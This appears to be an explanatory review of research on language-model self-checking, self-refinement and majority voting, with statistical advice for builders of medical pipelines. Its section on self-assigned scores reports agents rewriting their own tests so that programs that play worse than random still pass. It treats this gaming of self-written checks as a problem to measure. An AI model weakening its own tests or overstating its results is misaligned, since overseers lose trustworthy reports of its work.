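*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei et al., 2026) measured each stage of checking for ten terminal agents, which are language models that complete computing tasks by typing commands. The researchers used other language models to find the point where each agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the official tests to learn whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

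| Question | Average for ten agents |
|---|---|
| Did the agent check its solution at all? | 99.5% |
| What share of wrong solutions did it catch? | 61.4% |
| What share of right solutions did it pass? | 90.3% |
| When it reported an error, how often was there one? | 92.7% |
| When it found no error, how often was the solution right? | 51.5% |
| After catching an error, how often did it finish with a right solution? | 49.4% |

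The agents caught and repaired about 30% of their wrong solutions (the catch rate multiplied by the repair rate). They could run their programs and see what happened, which a model reviewing a medical answer from memory can't do.

The 51.5% makes the verifiers look worse than they were, because the share of passed solutions that are right depends on how many were right before checking. The published averages imply that only about 31% were. If 90% had been right, about 95% of the solutions the same verifiers passed would have been right, but only about 40% of those they rejected would have been wrong. A builder who tests a verifier on a set where half the drafts are wrong can therefore reuse the shares of right and wrong drafts it accepts, but has to recalculate how likely an accepted draft is to be right when the mix of drafts changes.

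Some verifiers never reject an answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran Reflexion, which retries after a failed check, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model judged all 300 of its answers correct, so it never retried. Reflexion had become a single ordinary attempt, which made its score look good for the compute it used. Counting rejected drafts during testing would reveal this problem.

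The verifier's scores can also show whether its verdict should overrule a majority vote. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, small models answered each school maths problem four times. An answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), and an answer with a single vote was right 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). Choosing the single-vote answer over the majority is therefore justified only if the verifier is at least about 32 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one.

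That ratio was 1.6 when the small models checked their own answers and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. The results of the full test matched this forecast. With the same prompt and the same 1,170 sets of answers, self-checking corrected 18 wrong majority answers and made 57 correct ones wrong, while the larger model corrected 61 and made 2 wrong.

### A rival that costs the same

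Extra model calls can raise accuracy even without any criticism, so a loop's fair rival is another method that costs as much.

| Procedure | Model calls | Calls the user waits for in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | 1 |
| Draft and one round of criticism and rewriting | 3 | 3 |
| Draft and three rounds | 7 | 7 |
| Ten drafts and a majority vote | 10 | 1 |

Counted by model calls, a three-round loop should be compared with a vote over seven drafts. Calls are only a rough measure, because a critique is often shorter than a draft. In Mirzaei's tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, three rounds of Self-Refine generated about as much text as five drafts. The total bill is usually the best measure, because the loop also feeds earlier text back into the model, and many services charge for that too.

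Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question and used subsets of them to work out how a vote would score with any number of answers up to 16. The tests covered seven methods, three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and 150 questions from each of two maths sets. In 36 comparisons with equal numbers of generated tokens, no method reliably beat the vote. With the largest model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 percentage points lower than the vote on school maths and 6.3 points lower on harder problems.

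Ten of the 36 differences were statistically significant, and all ten were unfavorable to methods in which the model inspected its own work. Only two remained significant after a strict correction for making 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the study could typically detect differences of 5 or 6 points, so it could have missed a small benefit.

One of these comparisons used even the same eight answers for both methods. Either the model chose the best answer or a program picked the most common one. The smallest model's choices scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower than the most common answers on the two question sets. The largest model's choices scored 2.0 and 1.3 points lower, which could be due to chance. A frontier model's choices might score higher than the most common answers, so builders should run this comparison with the model they plan to use.

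*Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) compares three popular methods but doesn't give them equal amounts of computation. Its summary reports that self-consistency with six samples raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, but the only comparison in the results section is 56.2% against 64.9%, a gain of 8.7 points. Self-reflection, with one critique and one revision, raised accuracy from 47.2% to 50.6%. The different starting scores suggest that the methods didn't work from the same drafts, so their gains can be compared only roughly.

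The third method had two models answer separately and accepted an answer only if they agreed. One model alone was right 48.7% of the time, and the agreement check accepted 47.4% of answers. The paper treats the closeness of these figures as a good sign and recommends the method for healthcare and law. But the figures could be close even if many of the accepted answers were wrong. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the accepted answers, which is the figure a hospital needs.

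### More answers or more checking?

A builder can also spend a fixed budget on more drafts or on more checks of each draft. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared a majority vote with a system that checks every solution several times and picks the one with the best average verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, 32 checks per solution let the system match the vote with a quarter as many solutions. This looks efficient until the checks enter the cost:

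> cost = number of solutions × (1 + checks per solution × length of a check relative to a solution)

The researchers allowed each check twice the length of a solution, so eight solutions with 32 checks each took as much computing as 8 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 520 solutions. When both methods used the same small amount of computing, voting did better. The checking system needed 8 times as much computing as voting to match it and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

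The pattern was similar for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which needed 4 times as much compute to match the vote and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%. On graduate-level science questions, a larger Llama model needed 256 times as much to gain 2.5%, which is fewer than two of the test's 64 questions.

Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may appear in too few samples to win a vote. Voting also stopped improving after about 128 samples, so any extra compute had to be used another way to improve results. Few pipelines for medical questions will generate that many samples per answer, so the natural comparison for a self-check is a vote over a small number of samples.

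Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to revision in *Refining Over Resampling*. They had a model write eight answers to each question and criticise and rewrite each one four times, then took a vote. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths, this scored 58.0%, against 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised answers. But each round took three calls per answer, so the method made 104 calls per question, compared with 8 for the simple vote. The researchers acknowledge that they matched the two methods on number of answers, not on computation. Without the critique the score was still 55.6%, so most of the gain came from the extra attempts at writing the answers.

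Another alternative to revision is a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested this on competition maths with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| Same attempt, then always check | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Same attempt, then check only likely failures | 76.3% | 7,104 |
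| First attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Letting the model finish its answers (last row) raises accuracy as much as checking seems to, by more than 16 points over the first row, and takes much less computation. On school maths, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 answers that the limit had cut off, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on finished answers. On everyday knowledge questions, always checking lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

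When the checker is a stronger model than the writer, the builder should also test how well the checker answers the questions alone. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this test. If gpt-oss-120b gets more problems right by solving them itself than by selecting among a small model's solutions, the builder has little reason to use the small model, except perhaps to save money.

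### Telling a gain from luck

GPT-4o's gain on MedQA, in the medical loop by Zhan and colleagues, was a net 13 answers out of 1,273. Suppose that revision repaired 40 answers and spoiled 27. McNemar's test looks only at the 67 answers that changed. If revision did no good overall, each change would be as likely to spoil an answer as to repair one, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the two counts:

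> (40 − 27)² / (40 + 27) = 169 / 67 = 2.52

The usual cut-off is 3.84, a value that chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time. A value of 2.52 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, so a useless revision step would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. The exact version of the test, which is better for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.14. With 13 answers repaired and none spoiled, the p-value would be about 0.0002.

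The result doesn't prove that revision is useless either, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.3. If 40 and 27 reflected the true rates, a builder would need to test nearly 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Trying many prompts makes lucky results more likely. If a builder tests 20 useless revision prompts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% significance level is 64%. The simplest protection is to choose a prompt using one set of questions and test only that prompt on another. The cancer fact-checker by Vladika and colleagues, for example, did much better on the set used to refine its prompts than on the others.

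A pipeline that makes no errors on 300 test cases could still have an error rate of nearly 1%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would answer all 300 correctly with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out only error rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. A service that answers 500 questions a day could therefore still give about five wrong answers daily.

If a pipeline makes no errors in testing, dividing 3 by the number of test cases gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence. Supporting a 98% accuracy threshold therefore takes about 150 cases without an error, and supporting 99.9% takes about 3,000. With 300 cases, the limit is 1% if there are no errors and about 1.6% if there is one. The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the questions the system will face, which exam questions are not.

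The false acceptance rate is harder to measure than accuracy because only wrong drafts count towards it. A model that scores 93.3% on MedQA produces about 85 wrong drafts. If the verifier accepts 34 of them, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 51%. At the same accuracy, a hospital's own set of 200 questions would yield only about 13 wrong drafts, too few to compare two verifiers. The builder can collect more by adding harder questions or saving the errors of earlier versions. Planted errors are a poor substitute because models detect them more easily than natural ones.

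### Reworded questions and changed facts

Testing each question in several wordings shows whether revision makes answers more stable, but it adds less evidence about accuracy than the number of answers suggests. If a model got the same result on all five wordings of each of 200 questions, the 1,000 answers would provide no more information about its accuracy than 200 answers, one per question. Evaluators should therefore treat each question, with all its wordings, as one unit when calculating confidence intervals.

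A pipeline should also change its answer when the facts change. Agrawal and colleagues rewrote maths problems so that the obvious method gave a wrong answer. In one, a girl earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times, and the tempting mistake is to pay her for every mowing. A small model checking a solution with this mistake quoted the condition word for word, then marked the wrong calculation as matching it. Of 41 self-checks on such problems, about 34 discussed the changed condition and still approved a solution that misused it.

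Accuracy by majority vote was 11.5 points lower on problems altered so that the obvious method no longer worked than on the originals. It didn't fall on altered problems where that method still worked, so new wording alone doesn't explain the drop. A medical version of the test could take a question whose right answer is apixaban and add that the patient has a mechanical heart valve. Apixaban would then be the wrong answer, but a pipeline that still gave it would appear consistent.

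The model under test should have no part in choosing the questions. In this study, an altered problem entered the test only if two models solved it correctly. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the outside checker, so it started with an advantage on those problems. For this reason, the researchers reported results on the original problems separately, and the checker's gains held there too.

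### Grading errors by harm

Two pipelines with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much harm their errors cause. Basu and Huynh describe the MediHall score, which gives a statement 0 if it invents or omits a disease, 0.3 if it gets the type of disease wrong, 0.6 if it gets a detail such as size or location wrong, and 1 if it is correct.

Averaging such scores can hide the worst errors. A report with nine correct statements and one invented disease averages 0.90, which is higher than the 0.88 for a report with seven correct statements and three slightly wrong measurements. The grades can also be wrong for a particular use. A wrong location scores 0.6, but a surgeon might remove the healthy kidney if the report says "left kidney" instead of "right kidney".

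Counting the errors in each severity grade separately is safer than averaging them across grades. The builder should count them before and after revision, because a revision step that corrects ten harmless errors but introduces one fatal dose raises accuracy while making the system more dangerous. Graders need written rules and practice cases, and the builder should measure how well they agree before relying on their grades. In the study of 34 models, radiologists who rated the harm of wrong answers agreed barely more than they would have by chance.

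### Scores the system gives itself

An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for outside ones. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its program and the tests for that program. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's program for Pong passed all its tests and lost every game 21 to 0, the largest possible margin.

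Tests can mislead even when the models don't cheat, because a test can share a mistaken assumption with the program or cover only situations the program already handles. Rules against weakening the tests didn't reliably help, but a hidden test helped. It compared each new program with the previous one and reported only "accept" or "reject". On the game Breakout, it raised the average score for all six models in that experiment, from 7.9 to 30.0 in the best case. Revealing the hidden test's scores to the models reduced the benefit for five of the six.

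Game programs are very different from medical answers, and each average is based on only three runs, whose results varied widely. But a checklist that a model writes for its own medical answer has the same weakness. If the model lacks the information that a drug is dangerous in kidney disease, it will leave kidney function off the list. A builder should keep a set of test questions out of development and check the pipeline's results on them as rarely as possible.

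A system's own ratings can also be misleading about the effect of extra rounds of revision. *BioAgents* (Mehandru, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for genetic data analysis built from a small model, Phi-3. The system rated its answers and tried again when a rating fell below a threshold. Answers that took more rounds ended with lower ratings, and the researchers concluded that repeated refinement can damage quality.

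That may be true, but the same pattern would appear even if refinement had no effect, because only low-rated answers went through more rounds, which left the later rounds with a larger share of difficult questions. The system also rated its own answers, and the evaluation covered only three workflows. To measure the effect of extra rounds, a builder should run every test question through the same number of rounds, save the answer after each one, and have an independent evaluator score all the saved answers.

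### Evidence from outside exams

Basu and Huynh provide the broadest review of healthcare applications, covering 44 studies up to April 2025. Ten of these tested some form of self-reflection. The reviewers rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Common weaknesses were small test sets, no clinical validation and too little comparison with established benchmarks.

A table in the review lists the benefit of self-reflection as a 20% to 35% reduction in hallucinations, but the text gives the same range as an improvement in factual accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a 30% cut in errors would raise accuracy to 86%, while a 30% rise in accuracy would take it to an impossible 104%, so a reduction in hallucinations is the more plausible reading. The studies also used different definitions and measures, so the range does not predict how much a new system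 would benefit.

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that analyzes an agent's failures and adds steps to prevent them. During development, the program tested auditors that re-examined every finished answer. On questions about records of an agent's work, the auditors spoiled nine right answers and repaired five wrong ones. On questions about long conversations, they spoiled six and repaired two. These counts are small. If the auditors were equally likely to spoil an answer as to repair one, a split at least as uneven as the pooled 15 to 7 would still occur about 13% of the time.

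The checks that the program kept came earlier. One compared a note with its source text before the agent saved the note to memory. The systems with these checks did better on new tasks, but they also had other changes, so the results don't isolate the effect of the checks. A medical pipeline could similarly compare the extracted kidney function or list of medicines with the patient's record before the model drafts any advice. A builder can test earlier and later checks on the same cases.

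Basu and Huynh also list limited prospective testing, or testing on new cases as they arise in real care, as a weakness of the evidence. A hospital can start a prospective test without risk to patients by running the pipeline on incoming questions and hiding its output from doctors, who answer as usual. If the results are good enough to show doctors, the hospital can then turn on the self-check for a random half of the questions and keep everything else the same. Comparing a complete new system with no system would not show whether the self-check contributed anything.

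Live questions have no answer key, so experts have to review a sample that includes answers the verifier accepted. If they see only rejected drafts, they can count false alarms but can't find the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. If 2% of released answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 released answers would contain about six wrong answers.
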